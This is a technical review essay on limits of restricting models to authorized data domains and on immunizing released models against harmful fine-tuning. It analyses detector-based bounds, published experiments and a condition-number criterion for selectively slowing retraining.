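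Mansour and Heckel ran the same kind of test on seven large collections of web text used to train language models. All seven come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and differ mainly in how their makers extracted and filtered the text. For the pair C4 and FineWeb, a detector identified the source of 87.4% of passages, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

Much of the difference was in the formatting. After Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from both collections, a newly trained detector reached 72.4% accuracy. When a language model rewrote the passages with as little formatting as possible, accuracy was 66.0%. The corresponding lower bounds on total variation distance are 0.75 for the original text, 0.45 with the formatting removed and 0.32 for the rewritten passages. A restriction that relied on layout would be much weaker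 once users pasted in plain text.

Mansour and Heckel also trained a small language model on each collection and tested it on the others, so their results let us compare detection with ordinary transfer. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was than that of a model trained on the test collection itself.

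| Pair | Detector accuracy | Trained on first, tested on second | Trained on second, tested on first |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 and DolmaCC | 69.4% | 3% higher | 16% higher |
| RefinedWeb and DolmaCC | 88.3% | 3% higher | 42% higher |
| FineWeb and DCLM | 99.2% | 64% higher | 20% higher |

Models trained on C4 and on RefinedWeb do almost equally well on DolmaCC, although RefinedWeb is much easier to distinguish from DolmaCC than C4 is. Transfer also depends on direction, whereas the proxy A-distance and total variation distance are symmetric. Between RefinedWeb and DolmaCC, the transfer penalty is 3% in one direction and 42% in the other.

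Detection and transfer are still related. Across all 42 ordered pairs in Mansour and Heckel's results, detector accuracy and the rise in perplexity have a rank correlation of about 0.55, where 1 means both measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation falls to about 0.40 without DCLM, which is especially easy to recognise because of its extra line breaks.

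### How well does distance predict ordinary transfer?

Two larger studies compare distances with the performance of models that nobody had restricted. Neither tests whether distance predicts how well a restriction holds.

*OT on the Map* trained models on data from one country and tested them on data from another. Accuracy generally dropped more when the distance between the domains was greater. One version of the distance used only the locations of the data, which the pretrained network GeoCLIP converted into features. The absolute rank correlation between this distance and the accuracy loss was 0.70 for Flickr photographs, 0.65 for satellite images of land use and 0.54 for Flickr captions, but only 0.33 for a collection of photographs of common objects.

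These predictions are useful for choosing training data, but they leave much of the variation in loss unexplained. A straight line fitted to the GeoCLIP distances accounted for 31% of the variation for captions and 41% for satellite images. In both cases, the distance based on places predicted loss better than the distance based on the captions or images themselves, whose correlations were 0.40 and 0.46. This may be because places reflect differences in climate, buildings and habits that matter for the task, while a general-purpose network's features include much that doesn't.

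Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, compared 23 measures in more than 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets. They took networks trained on one dataset and fine-tuned them on another, so their results concern users who can retrain a model. They distinguished final accuracy from the benefit of transfer, which is the improvement over a network that started from random weights.

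Sorkhei and colleagues found that when both the images and the task changed, closer domains tended to have lower final accuracy. A distance between images doesn't measure how hard the new task is. Most of the distances predicted the benefit of transfer better than they predicted final accuracy. When only the style of the images changed and the categories stayed the same, a transport distance predicted this benefit best among the existing measures, narrowly ahead of one based on MMD and another that compares fitted Gaussians.

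A simpler method was more reliable than any of them. Sorkhei and colleagues passed labelled images from the new dataset through the original network, without retraining it. They then predicted the label of each image in a held-out fifth of the dataset from the labels of the 200 images with the most similar features. The accuracy of these predictions was the only measure with a positive correlation in every experiment. It works because it tests whether the network's features already separate the new categories. An owner who gets a high score on an ordinary model therefore knows that there is a skill to block, but not whether B's inputs differ enough from A's to block it.

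## Do restrictions hold less well between more similar domains?

The exact limit implies that a restriction must weaken as A and B become harder to tell apart. Testing this requires many pairs of domains, a measured distance for each pair, and a restriction trained on each pair. No published experiment appears to have all three. However, several papers report results for every pair in a collection of domains, and we can compare those results with how similar the domains seem. In all the experiments below, the owner had samples of B during training and nobody retrained the model afterwards.

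### Digits

Wang and colleagues trained restricted networks for all twenty ordered pairs of five digit datasets. Without the restriction, accuracy on B ranged from 26.8% (USPS to SVHN) to 97.0% (MNIST-M to MNIST). With it, accuracy on B was 8.6% for USPS to SVHN and 11.7% for MNIST-M to MNIST, which suggests that easy transfer did not make blocking much harder. Over all twenty pairs, accuracy on B after restriction lay between 6.8% and 19.1%, and accuracy on A fell by about two points at most.

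The correlation between ordinary and restricted accuracy, calculated here from the published table, is only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance with twenty pairs. Removing one pair, MNIST-M to SVHN, raises it to 0.31.

The digits are a poor test of the limit, though, because every pair is far apart. In each pair, the restricted network's error on B exceeded its error on A by about 70 percentage points or more. If the collections share a labelling function, the total variation distance is therefore at least about 0.70 for every pair, including the one with 97% transfer. The limit evidently allowed a nearly complete block in all twenty cases, so it gives no reason to expect a strong relationship.

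The remaining differences may have little to do with skill. Zeng and Lu noticed that their restricted text classifiers tended to give the same label to every input from B. A digit network that always gave the same answer would score that digit's share of B. About a fifth of the digits in SVHN are 1s, so a network that answered "1" to every photograph would score close to the 19.1% that remained for MNIST-M to SVHN, the highest of the twenty figures.

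The results from MNIST to USPS also suggest that the model is giving a constant answer rather than using leftover skill. Wang and colleagues varied the two scaling factors in their training objective, each over a fifty-fold range, and accuracy on USPS stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% in all nine settings. Accuracy from leftover skill would probably vary more. Calculating the accuracy for each digit and then averaging the ten values would settle this, because a constant answer would score exactly 10%.

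Low accuracy can even hide a skill that the restriction has improved. *Say No to Freeloader* restricted a model that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using one collection from China and one from Montgomery County in the United States. Average accuracy on the prohibited collection fell by 51 points, or 76%, which implies a fall from roughly 67% to roughly 16%. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who swapped them would be right about 84% of the time, more often than with the unrestricted model. Training used the prohibited collection's labels to make the answers wrong, which also taught the network the task.

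### The same pictures with and without a stamp

The ownership experiment comes closest, in Wang and colleagues' work, to deliberately changing the distance between domains. A is a collection of plain images, and B is the same collection with the stamp. An unrestricted network is about equally accurate on both versions in some collections, and at most nine percentage points less accurate on the stamped version. After restriction, accuracy in all eight collections was between 10.1% and 15.4% on the stamped images and between 86.2% and 99.2% on the plain ones. The restriction therefore worked as well on these similar domains as on any others in the paper.

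However, the stamp was stronger for some datasets than for others. It added 20 to the red value for simple images such as MNIST, 80 for more complicated ones such as CIFAR10, and 100 for VisDA, a collection of rendered and real objects. Wang and colleagues explain that complicated images needed a stronger stamp for the network to distinguish the two versions.

The limit probably doesn't explain that result, because the two versions were almost certainly easy to tell apart at the weaker strength, and the network's training failed to use the difference. The stamp changes a pixel if its row or column number is even, which leaves one pixel in four untouched. A CIFAR10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a simple detector could compare the 256 untouched ones with their stamped neighbours. If the red values of neighbouring pixels typically differ by 20, and the differences are roughly independent, their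 average would typically be off by only 20/√256, or 1.25. A stamp of strength 20 would shift that average by sixteen times as much.

This suggests that a restriction can fail well before the limit requires it to. Seeing the failures would have been useful, but Wang and colleagues report only the strengths they settled on.

### Five kinds of text

Zeng and Lu's text genres seem closer together than the digit collections. All five genres (*Slate* articles, telephone conversations, government documents, travel writing and fiction) come from the same benchmark and share a three-way task. Ordinary accuracy on B ranged from 71.6% to 80.4% over the twenty ordered pairs. After restriction it ranged from 32.6% to 40.0%, where chance is 33.3%.

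Ordinary transfer is again a poor predictor of how much transfer remains with the restriction in place. The correlation, calculated from the two published tables, is 0.19, and the pair with the most ordinary transfer, travel writing to government documents, ended up close to chance.

But the pairs that kept the most accuracy have something in common.

| A | B | Ordinary accuracy on B | After restriction |
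|---|---|---|---|
| *Slate* | Government | 80.1% | 40.0% |
| Fiction | *Slate* | 73.4% | 39.1% |
| Government | *Slate* | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Travel | *Slate* | 71.6% | 36.9% |
| *Slate* | Fiction | 76.8% | 36.6% |

All five involve *Slate*. The eight pairs with *Slate* averaged 36.6%, and the other twelve averaged 34.4%. The difference is small, and sampling error on a single result is about one point. But when Zeng and Lu ran Wang and colleagues' original method on the same genres, with B's labels, the six pairs that kept the most accuracy also all involved *Slate*. These runs shared test passages, so they aren't independent, but the pattern doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

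A plausible reason is that a general magazine overlaps with the other kinds of writing. An article about Congress can read like a government document, and a personal essay can read like fiction. A magazine article is much less likely to read like a transcribed telephone call, and the two pairs that combine *Slate* with telephone conversations kept only 34.2% and 33.7%.

The limit predicts this when some prohibited inputs look like authorized ones. Suppose a restricted model answers some government passages as well as an ordinary model does and guesses on the rest. To score 40.0%, it would have to answer about 14% of them normally. Perhaps one government passage in seven is too similar to *Slate* to tell apart, or perhaps the training missed some differences. Zeng and Lu did not report how well a detector could separate the genres, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

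### Secret keys

Zeng and Lu also tested domains that differ only by a secret key, because an owner might want paying members to keep access to B without having to store a second model. A member supplies the key, and the model should then work on B as well as on A.

In one version the key is a deliberately ungrammatical sentence, "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others", placed before the text. In the other it is an adapter, a small network with 99,000 parameters that alters the numbers representing each word before they enter the main model. The same passage appears twice in training, once with the key and once without. Training pulls the features of B with the key towards those of A, and pushes the features of B without the key away from both.

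Two parts of the objective, MMD and a domain classifier, separate the domains. Zeng and Lu removed them one at a time. The figures are average accuracies.

| Key | Training | A | B without key | B with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Full objective | 77.5% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Sentence | No domain classifier | 76.9% | 39.5% | 69.5% |
| Sentence | No MMD | 70.3% | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Adapter | Full objective | 77.7% | 36.1% | 74.4% |
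| Adapter | No domain classifier | 70.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Adapter | No MMD | 73.4% | 46.4% | 68.6% |

In two of the six cases, the key made almost no difference. Without MMD, the sentence failed to unlock the model, which did badly on B with or without the key. The adapter version failed to lock when the domain classifier was removed, so the model did fairly well on B even without the key.

These failures must come from the training rather than the distance between the domains, because the full objective produced gaps of 34 and 38 points on the same passages with the same kind of network. In the sentence version, the distance was not small either, since a program could separate the two domains perfectly by looking for the key.

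Zeng and Lu offer an explanation for each failure. The domain classifier can easily detect the key sentence, but this alone doesn't bring the features of the keyed passages close to those of A. The final classifier has learned only from A, so its predictions for the keyed passages are then unreliable.

The adapter has a different problem, because it starts out passing its input through unchanged. B therefore has the same features with the adapter as without it. One MMD term pulls those features towards A and the other pushes them away. If the two terms have equal weight and are below the cap, they cancel in the main network and train only the adapter. The domain classifier also trains the main network to separate the two versions of B. Similarity is thus an obstacle at the start of training, which a good choice of objective overcame, whereas the limit concerns what the best possible model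 could do.

### The best evidence for an effect

The supplementary results of *Say No to Freeloader* give the clearest sign that similar domains are harder to block. Its method, CUPI-domain, builds an artificial domain between A and B by replacing the average and spread of B's image features with values derived from A's images. The result has roughly the content of B in the style of A. Training then makes the network fail on both this artificial domain and B.

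The tests included Office-Home, which has 15,500 images of 65 kinds of object in four styles: artistic images, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. The network was a Swin transformer, a newer design than those used in the digit experiments. Restriction hardly changed accuracy on A in any of the four styles. The next table gives accuracy on B before and after restriction and, in brackets, the share of the original accuracy that remained.

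| Pair | First authorized, second prohibited | Second authorized, first prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic, real-world | 72.2% → 26.3% (36%) | 63.8% → 32.0% (50%) |
| Product, real-world | 72.7% → 22.1% (30%) | 75.5% → 16.4% (22%) |
| Artistic, product | 64.9% → 8.1% (12%) | 56.6% → 7.8% (14%) |
| Real-world, clip art | 49.2% → 4.4% (9%) | 68.8% → 4.9% (7%) |
| Product, clip art | 45.2% → 2.3% (5%) | 63.5% → 2.6% (4%) |
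| Artistic, clip art | 47.1% → 2.1% (4%) | 57.8% → 2.3% (4%) |

The correlation between ordinary and restricted accuracy is 0.62 over the twelve results, again calculated from the published figures. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a pair with little ordinary transfer has little accuracy to keep. But ordinary transfer can't fully explain how much accuracy remains under restriction. From clip art to real-world photographs, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 4.9%. From real-world photographs to artistic images, it started lower, at 63.8%, but fell only to 32.0%.

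Which two styles are involved seems to matter. The six pairs rank in the same order by share in both directions, although the last two are nearly tied. This fits a symmetric measure such as total variation distance better than it fits ordinary transfer. The order also makes sense visually. Product pictures are often photographs, like the real-world images, and some paintings are realistic, but clip art has flat colours and hard outlines.

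DomainNet, which has 345 categories in six styles, shows a similar pattern over thirty ordered pairs. The two pairs that kept the largest share of their accuracy were paintings to photographs, where it fell from 45.6% to 35.2%, and photographs to paintings, where it fell from 40.3% to 20.1%. In all ten pairs involving quick line drawings, accuracy fell to chance level (0.3% or less). Low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since accuracy fell from 13.8% to 0.0% from clip art to quick line drawings, but only from 13.6% to 4.9% from paintings to infographics.

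The correlation between ordinary and restricted accuracy on DomainNet is 0.85, but this overstates the effect. If we leave out the line drawings and measure the share of accuracy that remains under the restriction, the correlation with ordinary transfer drops to 0.41.

These results are good evidence that CUPI-domain leaves more accuracy on the blocked style when the two styles look more alike. They are weaker evidence for the exact limit, because *Say No to Freeloader* doesn't report detector errors for these pairs. Perhaps half of the artistic images can't be told from photographs, though that seems high. Or the differences may exist but training didn't find them, as probably happened with the weak stamps. The cap on the loss could also contribute, as it may have with the unstamped synthetic digits.

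### Where restrictions break down

Hong and colleagues ran five methods on nine collections in a benchmark called NTLBench. Every run used the same older network (VGG-13), 64 × 64 pixel images and at most 50 passes through the data. They listed the domains in each collection in order and paired each with the next. All five methods did well on the digit collections but had difficulty with Office-Home and DomainNet. The table gives average accuracy on A and then on B for four of the methods.

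| Method | Digits | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7% / 56.0% | 66.4% / 36.9% | 45.6% / 9.9% |
| Original non-transferable learning | 95.6% / 12.2% | 64.8% / 32.4% | 7.6% / 1.4% |
| CUTI-domain | 97.0% / 9.5% | 56.7% / 17.8% | 14.0% / 2.0% |
| H-NTL | 97.5% / 9.6% | 51.1% / 17.0% | 33.3% / 2.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 96.7% / 8.8% | 11.6% / 2.3% | 0.8% / 0.3% |

The fifth method, SOPHON, lowered accuracy on A in Office-Home from 66.4% to 45.9%.

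On Office-Home, the original method kept its accuracy on A but barely reduced accuracy on B, while CUPI-domain produced a model that was nearly useless on both. On DomainNet, the original method also lost most of its accuracy on A.

Similarity between domains probably didn't cause the collapse on DomainNet. Its styles include line drawings and photographs, which a detector should separate easily, and ordinary transfer was only 9.9%. Most of the methods worked on RotatedMNIST, where the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. Ordinary accuracy on B there was 62.4%, and three of the five methods reduced it to between 10.8% and 15.5% with almost no loss on A. CUPI-domain reduced it only to 21.0% and SOPHON to 38.8%.

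The number of categories is a better candidate explanation. Office-Home has 65 and DomainNet has 345, while the digit datasets have ten and VisDA has twelve. More categories usually also mean fewer examples of each. Office-Home has about 60 images per category in each style, and Hong and colleagues trained on 80% of them. With so few examples, a network may not learn A well before training it to fail on B damages the features that both domains need.

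Small images may make this worse, since 64 × 64 pixels give little detail for distinguishing 345 categories. But size alone doesn't cause a collapse. Hong and colleagues used the same size for VisDA and for TerraInc, a wildlife photograph dataset, and every method kept at least 77% accuracy on A in both.

The comparison with *Say No to Freeloader* is the most informative. On Office-Home, CUPI-domain lost 54.7 points on A in NTLBench, but an average of only 0.13 points in *Say No to Freeloader*. On DomainNet, it lost 44.9 points in NTLBench and 3.6 in the paper. The collections are the same, so the distance between the styles can't explain the difference. The two tests used different networks, and probably different image sizes and training settings. *Say No to Freeloader* reports that CUPI-domain works better with a Swin transformer than with older networks, on both A and B. Researchers also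 have more reason to tune their own method carefully than one they are benchmarking, although Hong and colleagues did try five settings around the original values.

Line drawings are a particularly clear counterexample, because they seem the easiest style to tell from the others. When *Say No to Freeloader* reran the original non-transferable learning with line drawings as A, accuracy on A fell 48 points from 51%. CUPI-domain kept 44.1% accuracy on the same drawings and reduced accuracy on every other style to about chance, so a strong restriction was possible without breaking the model as the original method did.

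So a failed restriction is poor evidence that two domains are too similar. It is especially poor evidence when the model also loses its accuracy on A, because the limit always allows the owner to leave the model unchanged.

### Models that already recognise everything

The same question also arises for vision-language models, which learn from pictures and captions and can recognise objects in many styles without further training. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Kawamura, Goto and colleagues, 2025) aims to make such a model stop recognising objects in some styles while still recognising them in others. Its example is a self-driving car that should recognise real cars but not cars drawn on roadside advertisements.

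Kawamura and colleagues' baseline trains the model to answer correctly on the styles to keep and to spread its predictions evenly across classes on the style to forget. On Office-Home, with one style to forget, the model had 80.0% accuracy on the kept styles but an error of only 39.9% on the forgotten one. They attribute this to the model generalizing so well that its features for a drawn car and a photographed car lie close together, so training that affects one also affects the other.

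They then added a domain classifier and an MMD term to push the styles apart, and a component that adjusts the model's processing to each image. Error on the forgotten style rose to 64.3%, and accuracy on the kept styles fell slightly, to 77.9%. On a smaller version of DomainNet, error rose from 49.4% to 73.1%, and accuracy on the kept styles fell seven points.

The images were the same before and after, so the exact limit didn't change. The improvement therefore suggests that entangled features hinder training but don't set a fixed limit. More general models may take more work to make selective, even when the exact limit is high.

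Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, measured this entanglement directly. At each layer of the image network, they found the main directions along which each style's features vary, and compared those directions between forgotten and kept styles. The overlap was very high in nearly all layers. This doesn't imply that the styles are close in the sense that matters for the limit, because two groups of points can vary in the same directions without mixing. For example, numbers between 0 and 1 lie on the same line as numbers between 2 and 3, but the two groups are easy to separate.

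Udupa and colleagues also point out a problem with earlier tests of forgetting styles, which used the same categories in training and testing. A model that has learned to fail on drawn cars and buses may still recognise a drawn dinosaur. They argue that MMD contributes to this, because when training covers only a few categories, the difference between the average features of two styles partly reflects those categories. They propose training on between a quarter and all of the categories and testing on all of them, which varies how much of B the owner has seen while keeping the distance between the styles fixed.

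### A direct test

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have deliberately varied the distance between A and B and measured how well a restriction held. The experiment would require fairly few resources.

An obvious way to make two domains more similar is to fade one collection of images into the other. For instance, an experimenter could fade the backgrounds of MNIST-M in ten steps until only plain MNIST digits remained. But this would change how the images look much more than how easy they are to tell apart. MNIST's backgrounds are almost entirely pure black, so even a very faint background would show that an image came from the faded collection. The total variation distance between the two collections would stay close to 1 until the last step.

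Mixing the collections works better, because replacing half of B with fresh images from A exactly halves the total variation distance. But this tests a special case, since the training objective then both rewards and penalizes correct answers on the same kind of image.

A cleaner design would set the distance between the domains directly. Both domains use MNIST digits with a plain grey border. For each image, the experimenter draws a number s from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for A and on δ for B, and sets the border's brightness to 80 + 20s. Nothing else differs between the domains. Apart from a little rounding, the domains are then exactly as hard to distinguish as the two bell curves, so the earlier formula gives the limit. The table shows this limit when the model is allowed to be wrong on 5% of A and the digits are otherwise easy to read.

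| Separation δ | Accuracy of best detector | Highest error on B, guessing | Highest error on B, answering wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Ordinary transfer should be nearly perfect in every row, since a normal network gains nothing by using the border. This avoids the main weakness of the published comparisons, which is that domain similarity, task difficulty and the number of categories all change together.

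At each separation, the experimenter would train a detector, an ordinary digit reader and several restricted networks, each with a different weight on the loss for B. The experimenter would also build a restricted model by hand by putting the detector in front of the digit reader. Tests on fresh images would show the highest error on B that each method reaches while its error on A stays at 5%. If the trained networks came close to the predicted values, the limit would explain most of what restrictions can and can't do in this setting. If they fell well short but the hand-built model didn't, the training method would be at fault. An error on B clearly above the limit would suggest a mistake in the experiment, such as a border that reveals more than intended.

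For natural images, the experimenter would have to use the mistakes of several strong detectors to estimate the distance between domains. *TMT* (2025), a method for adapting image segmentation to new settings, also uses a detector's mistakes to estimate this distance.

The accuracy results for Office-Home already exist, so only the detectors still need to be built. The restricted model authorized for real-world photographs lost no accuracy on them and scored 32.0% on artistic images, compared with 63.8% for the ordinary model. Combining the ordinary model with a detector, and guessing at random on every flagged image, would give the same result if the detector caught about half of the artistic images and almost never flagged a photograph. If no detector can do better, the restriction is already about as strong as it can be. If a detector caught 95% of the artistic images with as few false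 alarms, the combined model would score below 5% on them, and most of the restricted model's remaining accuracy on those images would be due to a failure of training.

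## Does the limit change when users can retrain the model?

The limit set by the best domain detector assumes that the mistakes the owner built into the model stay fixed. A user who has the weights and some labelled data from B can change those mistakes by training the model further. The limit still holds for this user, who can always leave the model as it is, but a strong restriction may not be possible even when the domains are easy to tell apart.

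In the proposed experiment with grey borders, for instance, a restricted model can score close to chance on B at a separation of 4. But to do well on A, it has to be able to read digits, which is the same skill the user wants for B. A model that puts a detector in front of a digit reader has the same weakness, because it still contains the whole reader. Protection against a user who can retrain the model therefore depends on how much training it takes to turn the released weights into a model that works on B.

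### The head start

A user with labelled examples of B can also ignore the restricted model and train a new one. *SOPHON* treats this as the worst case for the user, which gives a simple ceiling:

lowest error the user can reach on B ≤ the smaller of (the released model's error on B, the error of a new model trained from scratch).

The second quantity depends on the user's data and computing power, not on A or anything the owner does. A restriction can therefore remove at most the model's head start, which is how much better a user does by retraining the original model than by training a new one from scratch.

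*SOPHON* reports accuracy with and without pretraining for several datasets. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 62.7% accuracy after 20 passes through the data, while one first trained on ten easily recognised categories from ImageNet reached 84.8%. Pretraining therefore added 22 points. No restriction on the pretrained model could have held this user below 62.7%, however easily a detector could tell the ImageNet images from CIFAR-10, because the user could train from scratch. Pretraining added 23 points on CINIC, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and 25 points on STL. On the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, accuracy was high either way, so a restriction could have removed little.

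For a large language model, the head start makes up nearly all of the model's value to a user, because hardly anyone can afford to train one from scratch. But if the user can start from another published model, the restriction can remove only the advantage over that model.

Similar domains tend to give a larger head start. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (2024) studies this with artificial data, varying the share of A's features that B replaces with new ones. A network learns B while a penalty keeps its first layer close to the one learned on A. When the domains shared many features, error on B kept falling as the penalty grew stronger, so reusing A's features unchanged worked best. When they shared fewer, reuse helped only slightly, and only with a moderate penalty.

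*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) finds that the number of examples needed for fine-tuning depends both on the distance between the two tasks and on how the difference between the old and new weights lines up with the directions in which B's inputs vary. Those directions also affect how much an owner can slow a user down.

### Four conditions for immunization

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Domenic Rosati and co-authors, 2024) covers language models, with harmful text as B, and assumes a user who can't afford to train a model from scratch. It defines four conditions that a model must meet to count as immunized against retraining.

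Resistance concerns B itself. The owner sets a threshold for acceptable harmfulness, such as a score from a toxicity classifier. Under strong resistance, no amount of fine-tuning takes the model past the threshold. Under weak resistance, enough fine-tuning would take the model past it, but that requires more steps than the user can pay for.

Stability means the immunized model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Together, these two conditions resemble an ordinary restriction, with low error on A and high error on B, except that the error on B has to stay high after further training.

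A defence has to generalize because the user's data will differ from the owner's. Weaker generalization covers new examples of the same kind of harm, while stronger generalization also covers different kinds, such as when an owner immunizes a model against toxic text and a user trains it to answer harmful questions. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reports resistance to kinds of harm left out of the defence, but only when they came from the same distribution as the kinds included.

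Trainability means that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps. The paper makes this condition optional because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. However, it warns that without trainability, people with innocent purposes would have a strong reason to undo the protection.

The similarity of the domains matters mainly because the model must stay trainable on harmless tasks. Otherwise, the owner could try to block all retraining. Because of this requirement, the owner has to separate the blocked domain B from every harmless task that someone might want to teach the model, including tasks the owner has never seen. This gets harder the more widely resistance to retraining generalizes beyond the owner's examples of B, because it becomes more likely to affect a similar harmless task.

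A user with unlimited computing power can train a model from scratch, so the choice of weights alone can't provide strong resistance against that user. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests cryptographic methods that prevent anyone from changing the weights without authorization. Most other work aims for weak resistance, which means making B slow to learn.

### Slowing one task and not another

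*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines this aim exactly in a simple setting. Each input x is a list of D numbers. The owner releases a D × D matrix θ, which turns x into the features xᵀθ. The user keeps θ fixed and uses gradient descent on the squared error to train a linear probe, a set of weights w that predicts the labels from the features.

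How fast this goes depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For the probe on B, leaving out a constant factor, it is

H_B = θᵀ K_B θ, where K_B = X_Bᵀ X_B

and X_B contains the inputs from B, one per row. K_B is the covariance matrix of those inputs, apart from scaling, if each column averages zero. H_A and K_A are the same quantities for A.

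Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it makes slow progress along the flattest one. The slowdown depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. After t steps, the squared distance between w and its best value is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times what it was at the start. This guarantees a hundredfold reduction within about 16 steps when κ is 4, and within about 11,500 steps when κ is 2,500.

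Zheng and colleagues call the model immunized if it meets three requirements:

- The condition number for B is much larger with the features than with the raw inputs: κ(H_B) ≫ κ(K_B).
- The condition number for A is no larger with the features than with the raw inputs: κ(H_A) ≤ κ(K_A).
- The best achievable performance on A stays about the same.

Any invertible θ meets the third requirement exactly, because a linear probe can compensate for θ. But the same is true on B, so the best probe there is as accurate as it would be without θ, and the owner can only affect how long a user takes to find that probe.

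The first requirement uses raw inputs as its baseline, which in this setting amounts to training from scratch. An immunized linear model is therefore worse than no model at all for learning B, and a user who realised this would stop using it. To meet the definition, the owner must remove the model's whole head start and then make B harder to learn than it would be from scratch, but this added difficulty does nothing against a user who can train from scratch.

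### How alike is too alike for linear features?

Zheng and colleagues observe that both domains share θ, so the strength of immunization depends on the angles between the singular vectors of K_A and K_B. These vectors are the directions in which each domain's inputs vary, ordered from most variation to least. If the two domains' vectors all line up, Zheng and colleagues conclude, no θ can both maximize the condition number for B and minimize the one for A.

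This makes alignment look like the obstacle, but a small example shows that it isn't. Let each input have two numbers, with

K_A = diag(10000, 1) and K_B = diag(4, 1).

Both domains vary most along the first axis and least along the second, so the vectors line up perfectly. The model meets all three requirements if θ multiplies the first number by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. H_A then becomes diag(1, 1), and its condition number falls from 10,000 to 1. H_B becomes diag(0.0004, 1), and its condition number rises from 4 to 2,500.

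The formula behind the argument about angles, which is meant to give the singular values of θᵀKθ, is also wrong in general. For K = diag(4, 1) and a θ that only rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, it gives 2.5 and 2.5. The true values are still 4 and 1, because a rotation doesn't change singular values.

A better criterion compares how much the two domains vary in the same direction. For any direction in the input space, divide the variation of B along it by the variation of A. Let R be the largest such ratio divided by the smallest. In matrix terms,

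R = κ(K_A^(−1/2) K_B K_A^(−1/2)),

assuming that both covariance matrices are invertible. Then, for every invertible θ,

κ(H_B) ≤ R × κ(H_A).

To prove this, take any unit vector v. The curvature of B's loss along v is vᵀθᵀK_Bθv, which is the variation of B's inputs along the direction θv. The curvature of A's loss along v is the variation of A's inputs along that direction. The ratio of B's curvature to A's therefore lies between the smallest ratio, r_min, and the largest, r_max. So the largest singular value of H_B is at most r_max times that of H_A, and the smallest is at least r_min times that of H_A. Dividing the first inequality by the second gives the bound.

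The bound is exact when θ = K_A^(−1/2). H_A is then the identity matrix, with condition number 1, and H_B has condition number R. The two-number example used this θ. The ratios in that example are 4/10,000 and 1/1, so R is 2,500.

If K_B is a multiple of K_A, all the ratios are equal and R is 1. The two Hessians are then proportional for every θ, so anything that slows learning on B slows learning on A by the same factor.

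When the matrices are only nearly proportional, the bound limits how much the owner can gain. Swapping the roles of A and B in the proof, with θ as the identity, shows that κ(K_A) is at most R × κ(K_B). If the owner also keeps κ(H_A) at or below κ(K_A), the condition number for B can rise by a factor of at most R². For example, if no direction's ratio is more than 1.5 times any other's, that factor is at most 2.25, which is too small to count as "much larger". R therefore measures similarity in a way that suits this setting, and two domains are too alike when R is close to 1.

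### Why this is a different kind of similarity

R doesn't measure how easily a detector can tell the domains apart. Suppose A consists of the four points (±1, ±1), and B of the four points (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), all equally common within their domain. No point belongs to both, so a detector can separate them perfectly and the total variation distance is 1. But both covariance matrices are multiples of the identity, so R is 1 and linear features can't slow B selectively.

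R can also be large when the selectivity gap for querying users is small. If 99% of B comes from the same A and the other 1% lies at (±1000, 0), the gap can't exceed 0.01. But B's variance along the first axis is about 10,000 times its variance along the second, so R is about 10,000.

Detecting the domain matters again once the features can be nonlinear. In the example with four points in each domain, a nonlinear extractor could recognise the points from B and multiply only their first coordinate by 0.01. The condition number would then be 10,000 for B and still 1 for A. A deep network could do something similar whenever it can distinguish the domains and the user trains only the final layer. The bound does not cover a user who also retrains the extractor.

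Even a nonlinear extractor can't help when A and B contain the same inputs with different labels. With squared error, the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so any two tasks on the same inputs have the same condition number. An owner therefore can't allow one judgement about a photographed face and block another by changing the condition number. By contrast, one version of *SOPHON* uses B's labels and is meant to suppress one classification task, such as identifying race, while preserving others, such as identifying gender.

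The labels still affect how long learning takes. In the example with a condition number of 2,500, only the first input number is slow to learn. If the correct answer on B depends only on the second number, gradient descent can find the right probe in a single step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes the general point that a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for poor optimization. R therefore limits how much an owner can selectively slow learning, but a large R doesn't guarantee that the task that matters will be slowed.

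### What happened on real data

Zheng and colleagues train θ with two penalties added to the ordinary loss on A. One raises the condition number for B, and the other lowers it for A. They prove that each penalty works when applied alone in small enough steps, but note that the guarantees may not hold when the loss and both penalties are combined.

They summarise their results with a relative immunization ratio, the factor by which B's condition number changed divided by the factor for A. In a test on house sales, A was predicting a plot's area and B was predicting the sale price, using houses from different planning zones. B's condition number rose about 19-fold and A's fell about 20-fold, so the two changes contributed about equally to the ratio of 356. A comparison method reached a ratio of 93 even though B's condition number rose only 1.5-fold. A high ratio can therefore come almost entirely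 from making A easier, which does little to hinder a user who wants B.

The ratio can never exceed R², so the house-price result implies an R of at least 19, if the covariance matrices are invertible.

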